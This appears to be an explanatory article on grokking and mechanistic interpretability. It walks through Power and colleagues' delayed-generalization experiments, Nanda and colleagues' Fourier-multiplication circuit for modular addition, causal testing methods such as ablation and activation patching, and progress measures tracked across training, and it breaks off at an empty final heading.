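# Explaining grokking with mechanistic interpretability, from small networks to large ones

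## What grokking is and what a mechanistic explanation must show

Grokking occurs when a neural network's performance on unseen examples improves long after the network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described it in *Grokking*, using small networks that learned to fill in arithmetic tables. Those networks are small enough, and their tasks exact enough, that other researchers have since worked out the algorithms encoded in the weights of some of them. Such work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behavior by identifying the computation that its weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it produces for a given input) carry out. Much larger networks, including language models, sometimes produce learning curves that look like grokking, but it is much harder to establish whether the similarity extends to the computations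 behind those curves.

### The division table

Arithmetic modulo 97 wraps around at 97 the way the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Division modulo 97 yields 9,312 equations of the form a / b = c (97 choices for a, and 96 for b, since b cannot be zero). Power and colleagues trained a network on a random half of these equations and held back the other half. The network received each number as a symbol with no digits or order, so it could learn about 41 only from the equations that contain 41. It was a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights outside its embeddings.

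Training accuracy became nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 optimization steps, each a small adjustment of all the weights. Held-out accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached perfection only near step 1,000,000. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 50,000 would reasonably have concluded that the network had memorized its half of the table and learned nothing about division. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the team made the discovery by accident, when a member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run.

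The length of the delay depends heavily on the set-up. In a related task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one more percent of the data increased the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves stayed closer together. Pronounced grokking typically occurred near the smallest training set from which the network could generalize within the allotted steps. On some operations the network never generalized in that time. It failed on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

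### Loss, overfitting and weight decay

Accuracy is the fraction of answers that are right. Training instead tries to reduce the loss, a finer measure. For these tasks, the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training loss is the average over the training examples, and test loss is the average over the held-out ones. Training uses the training loss, not the test loss, to update the weights.

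Training loss and test loss usually fall together at first. Then the test loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, which is overfitting, and engineers normally stop training at that point. In the division run, the test loss rose from around step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell again. So for most of the plateau in accuracy, the network was getting worse on unseen equations as measured by loss, which is a finer measure than accuracy. This was possible because a training set has memorizing solutions, which are weights that fit each training example individually but fail on other examples.

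Researchers already knew that test loss can descend a second time, a pattern called double descent. Power and colleagues suspected that the second descent they saw was a different phenomenon, because it sometimes came tens of thousands of epochs after the training loss had become very small, and because held-out accuracy never fell along the way.

Weight decay is a training rule that continually shrinks the weights. At the settings that Power and colleagues used for most of their experiments (learning rate 0.001, decay 1), each step multiplies every weight by 0.999, in addition to making the update that reduces the loss. A weight that these updates don't maintain therefore halves in about 700 steps. This favors any solution that does the same job with smaller weights. On the permutation task, the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most other adjustments to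 training. Grokking doesn't strictly require weight decay, though, since the division run described above had none. The experimenters left it out to show how late generalization can begin.

### Inside a one-layer transformer

To see what had changed inside such a network, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied an even simpler one in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their network has a single layer and was trained on addition modulo 113. Its input is a sequence of three symbols, a, b and "=", and it gives its answer at the position of "=". An input passes through four kinds of component.

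The embedding turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers and adds a second vector that marks the symbol's position. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream, and later components read from it and add their results to it.

Attention moves information between positions. At the start, the vector at "=" contains no information about a or b. Each of four attention heads computes weights for the three positions, uses them to average the vectors at those positions, transforms the average with its own matrices and adds the result to the vector at "=".

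The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes that vector with 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and applies ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The MLP then multiplies the neurons' outputs by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

Finally the unembedding matrix converts the vector into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. The highest logit is the network's answer, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities. In symbols, leaving out bias terms:

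$$x' = x_{=} + \sum_j W_O^j W_V^j \sum_i A_i^j x_i$$

$$\text{logits} = W_U\left(x' + W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}\,x')\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedded vector at position i, $A_i^j$ is the weight that head j gives to that position, and the W's are learned matrices.

Anyone can print out every matrix in the network, but an explanation has to show why those particular numbers produce correct sums. Researchers usually explain this by finding a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit more formally as a subgraph of the network's computation, with components or features as its nodes and the flow of information as its edges. A generalizing circuit computes the rule behind the data, so it also works on examples the network was not trained on.

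### A delay, a phase change and a change of mechanism

People often use the word "grokking" for three things that don't always occur together. The first is a delay, in which held-out performance improves long after training performance does. The second is a phase change, in which the network gains some capability over a short stretch of training. The third is a change of mechanism, in which a generalizing circuit takes over from a memorizing solution. The delay is what defines grokking. Accuracy and loss curves are enough to establish a delay or a phase change, but establishing a change of mechanism requires evidence from inside the network.

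In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, limited data turned an ordinary phase change into grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers and drew fresh problems at every step. With 10 billion possible pairs, the network almost never saw the same problem twice, so training and test loss fell together, with no delay. The loss still fell in separate drops, or phase changes, as the network learned to produce each of the six digits of the answer. When they restricted the same kind of network to 700 problems, a wide gap opened between the two losses and the network grokked. Two other tasks behaved the same way with 512 examples.

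*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also reports delayed generalization in linear regression and Gaussian processes, statistical models with no layers of neurons and little internal structure for training to replace. A delay alone is therefore no evidence that one circuit has displaced another.

The generalizing circuit can form without delay. When Nanda and colleagues trained their modular-addition networks on 60 percent or more of the addition table, the networks generalized immediately and learned the same algorithm, built from sines and cosines, as the networks that had grokked. Finding a clean circuit in a trained network is therefore weak evidence about how the circuit formed.

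Definitions of grokking differ slightly. Nanda and colleagues use the term only for runs in which training and test loss first diverge, a definition they describe as stricter than that of Power and colleagues.

### What the causal tests can show

A proposed circuit is a hypothesis, and the standard way to test it is to interfere with the network and watch the output.

Ablation tests whether a model's behavior depends on part of its computation by replacing that part with zeros, its average activation, or its activation on another input. Nanda and colleagues tested the connection that lets the residual stream bypass the MLP. Replacing it with zeros left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, while replacing it with its average raised the loss to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷. Because the loss was still tiny, they judged that an explanation could ignore the connection. That judgment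 depended on which measure they used and how large a change they considered negligible.

If ablating a part, for example by setting its output to zero, destroys the behavior, the part was necessary, at least under that replacement. Zero is an arbitrary value and can push the network into states it never enters in normal use, so some of the damage may be general disruption. A part whose removal does no harm may still matter, because language models contain backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the head that normally does the work. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

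Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the network on one input, saves an internal activation, and copies it into a run on another input. Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter can copy in activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" and check whether the answer shifts toward "Paris". Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the activations that cause this shift come from the parts of the network that handle the landmark.

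The direction of the copying matters. Patching from a clean run, where the behavior occurs, into a corrupted run, where it does not, asks whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Patching from corrupted into clean asks whether the activation is necessary to maintain it. Neither answer implies the other, and Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on two others, A and B:

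| How C depends on A and B | Restore A alone in a corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in a clean run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C needs both | No effect | Behavior breaks |
| C needs either one | Behavior returns | No effect |

An experimenter who patched single components in only one direction would miss A in one of the two cases.

A component can also pass a test of sufficiency without being the whole circuit. In another of their made-up examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that brings the two words together and a neuron that recognizes the pair. Restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to bring the behavior back, because that activation already contains the head's result. The test finds a point that the information passes through, but the rest of the circuit may lie upstream. Patching also can't detect anything that the two prompts have in common,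 provides no evidence about prompts outside the tested set, and doesn't establish that a circuit is the smallest sufficient one.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. For circuits, researchers often measure it by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behavior remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much these scores depend on the details of the method in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They mainly studied a circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The score compares how strongly the circuit alone favors "Mary" over "John" with how strongly the full model does. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87 percent. Other reasonable ways of ablating gave scores above 100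 percent or below zero. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated individual connections at particular word positions, had a median well over 100 percent. Even with one method, scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit and the model behaved differently on many sentences even when the average score was good.

Some of this is measurement trouble, but some of it arises because the choice of ablation helps define the task that the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues also examined tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so their algorithms were known. In one of them, two kinds of ablation give different but correct answers about a connection that carries only information about word position, which is the same for every input. Ablating with zeros destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, while ablating with activations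 from another input leaves the information intact, so the connection does not count.

A mechanistic explanation should therefore rest on several kinds of evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, lists four results that should agree: patching the circuit in restores the behavior, ablating the circuit removes it, replacing the circuit with a simpler one preserves it, and the behavior responds the same way on held-out examples. Barez and colleagues add a control that compares the circuit with randomly chosen sets of components of the same size. They also warn that strict necessity and sufficiency are often unattainable, since many behaviors use several redundant pathways.

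### The question for larger networks

Suppose a large network's held-out performance on a task climbs long after its training performance has levelled off. What further evidence would show that the same internal changes occurred as in the small networks that researchers have analysed in detail?

The tests above examine a network at one moment. To show that its mechanism changed, researchers would need checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. At an early checkpoint, they would have to show that correct answers on the training examples rest on computation that fails on held-out ones. At a late checkpoint, they would have to find a circuit that computes the rule and show that answers to both kinds of example now depend on it. They would also need some measurement in between that shows the network shifting from the earlier computation to the circuit.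 Without that, a late rise in accuracy could have other explanations. For example, the circuit may have existed from early on, and some other part of the network, such as the formatting of answers, may have improved late.

Held-out accuracy may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a model answers new questions correctly. Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic analysis is needed when a claim concerns how a model produces a behavior. The claim that a large model has replaced memorization with a rule is of that kind. They also acknowledge that explanations of large models are often incomplete, and that most methods for finding circuits trace the production of a single token (a word or piece of a word), while the behavior of interest may span many. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual effort to analyze one small network with one circuit, and they expected larger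 models to use larger and more numerous circuits. Mikhail Belkin, a theorist at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of what networks now do.

In language-model pretraining, grokking is harder to identify, even before researchers can study its mechanism. A model that sees most of its text only once is closer to the five-digit addition runs with fresh problems than to the division table. There may be no period when it fits its training data as a whole but still fails on other data. If so, researchers have to look for delayed generalization in particular subsets of the data.

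## Reverse engineering one network that learned modular addition

To show that a generalizing circuit displaced a memorizing solution, researchers first have to find the circuit. Nanda and colleagues did this by training the one-layer network described above on addition modulo 113 and reverse engineering it after it had grokked. They concluded that the network turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and scores each possible answer by how close its angle is to the sum. They call this method Fourier multiplication.

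### The training run

The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. The network trained on 30 percent of them, about 3,830, and the rest formed the test set. Each optimization step used the whole training set, so one epoch (one pass through the data) was one step. The optimizer was AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately from that adaptive step. The learning rate and weight decay were the same as in most of Power and colleagues' experiments.

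Training accuracy soon reached 100 percent. Held-out accuracy stayed low at first and rose to nearly 100 percent after about 10,000 epochs. The run continued to epoch 40,000. Four more networks with the same design but different random seeds also grokked. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed most closely finished with a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with ln 113, or about 4.73, for a network that assigns equal probability to every answer.

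The network had no layer normalization, a rescaling step that most transformers include. Apart from adding vectors and multiplying them by fixed matrices, it therefore used only three operations to compute the logits from the input: the softmax that sets the attention weights, the multiplication of vectors by those weights, and the ReLU in the MLP.

### Addition as rotation

The numbers 0 to 112 can be placed at 113 evenly spaced points on a circle. Each number then has an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. A total beyond 112 continues around the circle, so 112 + 3 lands on 2, the correct answer modulo 113.

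At frequency k, the number n has the angle $w_k n$ on the circle, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$ and P = 113. Consecutive numbers don't have to be neighbors: at k = 14, for example, adding one to n moves 14 points along the circle. For every whole number k, adding 113 to n makes k full turns and returns to the same point, so the network needs no separate step to reduce modulo 113.

The algorithm begins in the embedding, which represents each angle by its cosine and sine, the two coordinates of the point on the circle. For a handful of frequencies, the network therefore starts with

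$$\cos(w_k a),\quad \sin(w_k a),\quad \cos(w_k b),\quad \sin(w_k b)$$

This takes no computation, because training can store any values in the embedding.

The attention and MLP layers then combine a with b. With $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$, the angle of the sum is $\theta + \varphi = w_k(a+b)$, and the standard identities give its cosine and sine:

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

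$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi$$

The output matrices compare the resulting angle with the angle of each possible answer c:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

For a given c, $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants that the weights can store, so this is a weighted sum, which a matrix can compute. Combining a with b is harder because it requires multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, and a fixed matrix can't do that.

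Finally, the unembedding adds up the frequencies, each with some strength $\alpha_k$:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo P. For other values of c, some cosines are high and others low, so they partly cancel.

Take P = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The right answer is 2, because 9 − 7 = 2. At k = 1, each number is a seventh of a turn. The coordinates (cosine, then sine) are (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. The identities give −0.22 for the cosine of the sum and 0.97 for the sine, which are the coordinates of 2. The scores for the seven possible answers are:

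| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the next-highest answers, its two neighbors on the circle, score 0.62. At k = 2 those neighbors are farther from the right answer, so adding the second frequency widens the gap from 0.38 to 1.60.

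With P = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones. The right answer scores 1, and the closest wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, so the gap is only about 0.0015. Because 113 is prime, choosing another k doesn't widen the gap and only changes which wrong answers come closest. At k = 14, they are the answers that are off by 8, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn.

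The softmax converts a lead of x logits into odds of eˣ to 1. To make the right answer 1,000 times as likely as the next most likely answer, a network with one frequency would have to multiply the cosine by about 4,500, and weight decay discourages weights that large.

Nanda and colleagues illustrate how more frequencies solve the problem. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35, so the two scores nearly cancel. An answer that is off by 16 scores well at both (0.994 and 0.961), but its score is clearly negative at k = 52. This network uses five frequencies. If all five had equal strength, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, still the one off by 16, would score about 2.59. Multiplying the scores by 3 would then give the right answer odds of at least 1,000 to 1 over that wrong answer.

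### Periodic weights

Nanda and colleagues found the waves with the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of cosines and sines. For a list f(0), …, f(112), it gives

$$f(n) = A_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{56}\left[A_k\cos(w_k n) + B_k\sin(w_k n)\right]$$

$$A_k = \frac{2}{113}\sum_{n=0}^{112} f(n)\cos(w_k n), \qquad B_k = \frac{2}{113}\sum_{n=0}^{112} f(n)\sin(w_k n)$$

where $A_0$ is the average of the list. Frequencies above 56 would add nothing, because on whole numbers the waves at k and 113 − k coincide apart from the sign of the sine.

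The transform replaces 113 numbers with 113 coefficients and loses no information. It works on any list, including random noise, so being able to write the weights as waves doesn't show that they have any structure. But noise would give coefficients of broadly similar size at all 56 frequencies, whereas in this network a few were large and the rest were close to zero.

Only six frequencies in the embedding matrix had a norm (overall size) clearly above zero. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of them, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. One attention head's weight on the input a was also periodic in a and b, at frequency 35, and so was one MLP neuron's activation, at frequency 42.

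For quantities that depend on both a and b, the transform uses products of a wave in a and a wave in b, which makes 12,769 components. Only 20 were significant in the logits. They were the four products of a sine or cosine of a with a sine or cosine of b at each of the five key frequencies, which are exactly the products the identities require.

Such a pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance, but it doesn't show that the network uses the waves as the algorithm requires. For example, the sixth frequency is clearly present in the embedding, but the later layers make little use of it.

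### From neurons to answers

Because the connection around the MLP makes so little difference, the logits are close to the neurons' activations multiplied by a single matrix, the product of $W_U$ and $W_{out}$. Nanda and colleagues call it the neuron-logit map, $W_L$. It has a row for each of the 113 answers and a column for each of the 512 neurons. A matrix of this shape can have a rank of up to 113, meaning that the logits could depend on 113 independent combinations of neurons. Here ten combinations account for almost everything. The weight from neuron i to answer c is approximately

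$$(W_L)_{c,i} \approx \sum_k \left[u_{k,i}\cos(w_k c) + v_{k,i}\sin(w_k c)\right]$$

where the sum runs over the five key frequencies. For each k, the 512 numbers $u_{k,i}$ specify one combination of neurons, $u_k$, and the 512 numbers $v_{k,i}$ specify another, $v_k$. The part of $W_L$ that the formula omits has a norm of less than 0.55 percent of the whole.

If the network uses Fourier multiplication, the combination $u_k$ should produce a multiple of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$, and $v_k$ a multiple of $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, an undated set of research notes on the paper, gives the example that the inputs 8 + 0 and 4 + 4 should produce the same value. Nanda and colleagues computed the combinations for all pairs of inputs and took their Fourier transforms. For $u_{14}$, the two largest terms were the product of the two cosines, with a coefficient of 44.6, and the product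 of the two sines, with a coefficient of −43.6. Their sum is close to $44.1\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$.

The identity requires the two products to have equal size and opposite signs. The transform does not force this, so the near match is real evidence. The largest mismatch among the ten combinations was 60.5 against 65.5, at k = 52.

The fraction of variance explained is the share of a quantity's variation that an approximation reproduces. A single cosine or sine of a + b explained between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the variance in each of the ten combinations.

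Nanda and colleagues then fitted the formula directly to the network's logits. The network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 inputs, about 1.44 million values in total. They varied only the five strengths $\alpha_k$, and the formula explained 95 percent of the variance.

### Single neurons and attention heads

These results show that combinations of neurons contain the waves of a + b. To see how the waves get there, Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with a degree-2 polynomial, a weighted sum of a constant, the sines and cosines of a and b at a single key frequency, and products of two of these waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6 percent), this polynomial explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

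The outgoing weights showed the same division by frequency. The 44 neurons assigned to k = 14, for instance, affected the logits almost entirely through $\cos(w_{14}c)$ and $\sin(w_{14}c)$. So most of the MLP consists of five groups of neurons that work nearly independently, one for each key frequency.

The attention heads supply some of the products. Each head divides its attention between a and b, with at most 0.4 percent going to the "=" symbol on average. The weight on a closely follows

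$$0.5 + \alpha\left[\cos(w_k a) - \cos(w_k b)\right] + \beta\left[\sin(w_k a) - \sin(w_k b)\right]$$

with one frequency per head. This formula explained between 97.9 and 99.1 percent of the variance. The head multiplies the vector for a by this weight, and that vector already contains waves in a. A wave in b times a wave in a gives terms such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$, which the identities need.

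Only the heads at frequencies 35 and 52 work this way. The other two both have frequency 42, with almost exactly opposite coefficients, so when one gives more weight to a, the other gives less. They also transform the vectors in nearly the same way, so the variation in their attention cancels. Together they add the waves of a and b to the residual stream at all five frequencies without multiplying them. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads make up for it by amplifying the waves. If that is right, the MLP must produce most of the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 by itself.

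### Ablations

A good fit can still miss the part of a signal that matters, so Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network's computation with the fitted approximations, or deleted parts the algorithm doesn't need, and measured the loss again.

| Change | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves of a + b at the key frequencies in the MLP activations | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
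| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete the ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Delete every logit component outside the key frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five fitted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Deleting the ten combinations made the network worse than uniform guessing, even though 502 of the 512 dimensions of neuron activity remained. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss substantially, so the other four don't fully compensate for it the way backup heads in language models can. Deleting any single non-key frequency did no harm.

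Several deletions lowered the loss, which suggests that the deleted material was interfering with the right answer. The improvements look larger than they are, because accuracy was already perfect and the loss tiny. A fall in loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds roughly to the right answer's lead over the others growing from 15 logits to 17.

A lower loss also means that the simplified computation differs from the original. A perfectly faithful description would reproduce the network's small imperfections and its loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The five cosines describe the part of the network that solves the task, which is the relevant part for explaining how it adds. Nanda and colleagues applied the same ablations to earlier checkpoints to calculate the restricted and excluded losses, which they used to follow the circuit's growth.

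### How complete the explanation is

The evidence that the key frequencies carry the answer in this network is about as strong as such evidence gets. The structure is visible in the weights, the coefficients match a specific identity, and the ablations show that the network depends on the waves. The experimenters could also check all 12,769 inputs, whereas the GPT-2 circuit that Miller and colleagues examined was tested on a sample of sentences and might behave differently on others.

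The evidence for how the network computes the waves of a + b is weaker. The test that keeps only the ten combinations of neurons leaves the embedding, the attention heads and all 512 neurons in place. It shows that the answer passes through those combinations, but the result would be the same if the earlier layers produced the waves in some other way.

Replacing neurons with polynomials does test an earlier step, but only for 433 neurons. The other 79 kept their original activations, so the near-perfect result is not evidence about them. The final formula also leaves 5 percent of the variance in the logits unexplained. Deleting that remainder improves the loss, so the network doesn't need it to add, but it is still part of what the network computes and the algorithm doesn't account for it.

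The largest gap in the analysis is how the ReLU produces the polynomials. Nanda and colleagues fitted them to the neurons' observed activations rather than deriving them from the neurons' incoming weights and the ReLU. A fitted polynomial can even be negative, which a ReLU's output never is. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that the analysis describes the MLP's inputs and outputs but treats the layer itself as a black box. Checking the layer's behavior meant running it on every input, which someone could do without knowing how it worked. Yip and colleagues later gave an account of this step for a closely related network.

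*Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* makes the objection more bluntly, arguing that the analysis shows that a + b is present by the end of the network, which its accuracy had already implied, but not how the network composes the sum. This is too harsh, because perfect accuracy doesn't imply that the sum takes the form of sines and cosines at five frequencies. A network that had stored the table would get the same answers. The analysis of the attention heads also explains how some of the products arise, but the objection holds for the MLP.

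A fitted curve can also explain most of the variance and still have the wrong shape. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that ReLU MLPs trained on modular addition learn input weights close to square waves, which jump between two values. A single sine wave explains about 81 percent of the variance of a perfect square wave. This suggests that a sinusoid may sometimes be only the largest component of what a network has learned, but it doesn't show that the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, a different kind of network, learned square waves.

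### Other seeds, primes and depths

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on the other four seeds and found that these networks had learned the same algorithm as the first, but with different key frequencies. For example, one network used 40, 44 and 53, and another used 2, 9, 19 and 31. Each had three or four key frequencies, compared with five in the first network. Single waves of a + b explained between 92.7 and 99.3 percent of the variance in the combinations of neurons that feed the logits. Deleting the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while deleting all the others lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

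They then varied the share of the table used for training, the number of layers, the modulus, and the form of regularization (a constraint, such as weight decay, that discourages memorization). In some runs they replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly sets a proportion of the MLP neurons to zero at each training step.

| Networks | Runs | Key frequencies per network | Logit variance explained |
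| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on 40 to 90 percent of the table | 6 | 2 to 5 | 63.9 to 99.0% |
| Two layers | 5 | 3 to 5 | 84.0 to 91.8% |
| P = 53 | 5 | 3 to 4 | 88.5 to 98.2% |
| P = 109 | 5 | 4 to 5 | 95.2 to 98.5% |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 3 | 5 to 7 | 86.1 to 89.4% |
| Dropout, p = 0.2 | 3 | 8 to 9 | 71.3 to 74.2% |

Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network that trained with weight decay and generalized uses some variation of Fourier multiplication. The results for most of the runs support this. The clear exception is the network that trained on 80 percent of the table. Its test loss of 5.83 × 10⁻⁷ shows that it had learned to add, but the analysis found only two key frequencies, and cosines at those frequencies explained only 63.9 percent of the variance in its logits. The method for picking key frequencies may have missed some, or a good part of the logits may have another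 form. The fit can't distinguish between these explanations. The two-layer networks also fit less well than most of the one-layer networks, and the analysis of them covers only the final MLP.

Researchers have since used different methods to find similar waves in simpler networks. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with no attention on addition modulo 23 and found that each of the 512 neurons settled on one frequency. Together, the neurons covered all 11 available frequencies, so a network can solve the task with waves without relying on a small set of key frequencies. He and colleagues mainly trained on the complete addition table, with nothing held out, so these networks are evidence about the solution but not about the delay before a network generalizes.

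In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani applied this finding to training by penalizing embeddings and unembeddings that spread over many frequencies. Their networks trained up to three times faster without grokking. The penalty evidently helps a network reach the solution, but we can't use networks trained with it to determine what others learn without it.

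The dropout networks fit the algorithm least well as a group. Those with p = 0.5 had essentially perfect accuracy, and those with p = 0.2 reached about 99.6 percent, yet their embeddings were not sparse in the Fourier basis. Nanda and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies have equal norms and approaches 1 when a single frequency dominates. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.26 for the dropout networks' embeddings, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the networks in the table trained with weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suggest two reasons: networks with dropout take longer to grok and may not have finished training, and a network that loses random neurons at every step needs redundancy. They didn't test these explanations separately. The clean version of the circuit may therefore depend partly on weight decay as well as on the task. Architecture also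 matters, and some transformers solve modular addition with a related method called the Pizza algorithm.

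## Measuring the circuit while the network trains

Reverse engineering a trained network describes only its final weights. To find out when the circuit formed, Nanda and colleagues looked for the same waves in earlier checkpoints of the same run. They wanted a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly during training and tracks a capability before it shows in accuracy. The idea came from Barak and colleagues (2022), who had derived such a measure from theory for a different task. Nanda and colleagues built theirs from the circuit they had found.

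### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used two measures, both computed from the Fourier transform of the logits at a checkpoint. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the constant term and the waves of a + b at the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss after deleting only those waves. They computed excluded loss on the training examples, which a memorizing solution also gets right, to see how much the network's answers there depended on the circuit.

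An idealized lookup table gives the right answer a lead of 20 logits on every training pair and gives all answers equal logits on every other pair. Its training loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The table is spread thinly over many waves, so the key waves supply only about half a logit of the lead. Deleting the key waves leaves the excluded loss below 10⁻⁶, and keeping only them gives a restricted loss of about 4.2, not far below the 4.73 of uniform guessing.

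By contrast, if a network used only the Fourier circuit, its restricted loss would match its ordinary loss, and removing the key waves would make it assign every answer the same probability.

| Network | Training loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure lookup table | Low | High | Low |
| Pure Fourier circuit | Low | Low | High |

Both measures are defined using the finished circuit, so restricted loss was bound to end low and excluded loss was bound to end high. But the definitions don't determine when the losses change. If the circuit had appeared all at once, both losses would have changed abruptly at the same time as test accuracy.

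### Three periods in the main run

They didn't. Nanda and colleagues divide the run into three periods, followed by a stable one.

| Period | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

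For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary loss curves barely changed, while the network's correct answers on the training set depended more and more on the key frequencies. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, when the embedding and the neuron-logit map also became much sparser in the Fourier basis.

The networks trained from the other four seeds went through the same periods. All five networks finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied. In a two-layer network, excluded loss also changed fairly smoothly before the network grokked. A network trained without weight decay never grokked and its excluded loss never rose, so long training alone doesn't produce the rise.

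### Why accuracy jumps only in cleanup

The Fourier transform splits the logits exactly into a part at the key frequencies and a remainder. On training examples, the circuit and the memorizing solution both favor the right answer. On held-out examples, the circuit still favors the right answer, but the remainder can favor any answer.

Suppose that the circuit gives the right answer to a held-out pair a lead of 6 logits, while the memorizing part of the network gives some wrong answer a lead of 10. The wrong answer wins by 4 logits. If weight decay halves the memorizing part's contribution, the right answer wins by 1, even though the circuit hasn't changed. When many held-out pairs cross this threshold at about the same time, accuracy jumps. On this account, weight decay removes the memorizing part rather than the circuit because the circuit produces the same logits with smaller weights.

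Nanda and colleagues also found that keeping only the key frequencies improved accuracy during training. They conclude that the network had learned to generalize before it removed the noise.

Restricted accuracy can mislead, however. Keeping only waves of a + b averages the logits over all pairs with the same sum, including training pairs, so it spreads memorized answers to held-out pairs. The lookup table above has no information about any individual held-out pair, yet after this edit the right answer would usually have the highest logit, by about a quarter of a logit. Restricted loss is safer, because such a small lead leaves it close to the loss of uniform guessing.

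The circuit keeps getting stronger during cleanup while the memorizing part shrinks. Restricted loss falls throughout this phase, and its curve bends when test loss starts to drop. These curves don't establish how much each change contributes to the jump in test performance.

### What the measures can't do

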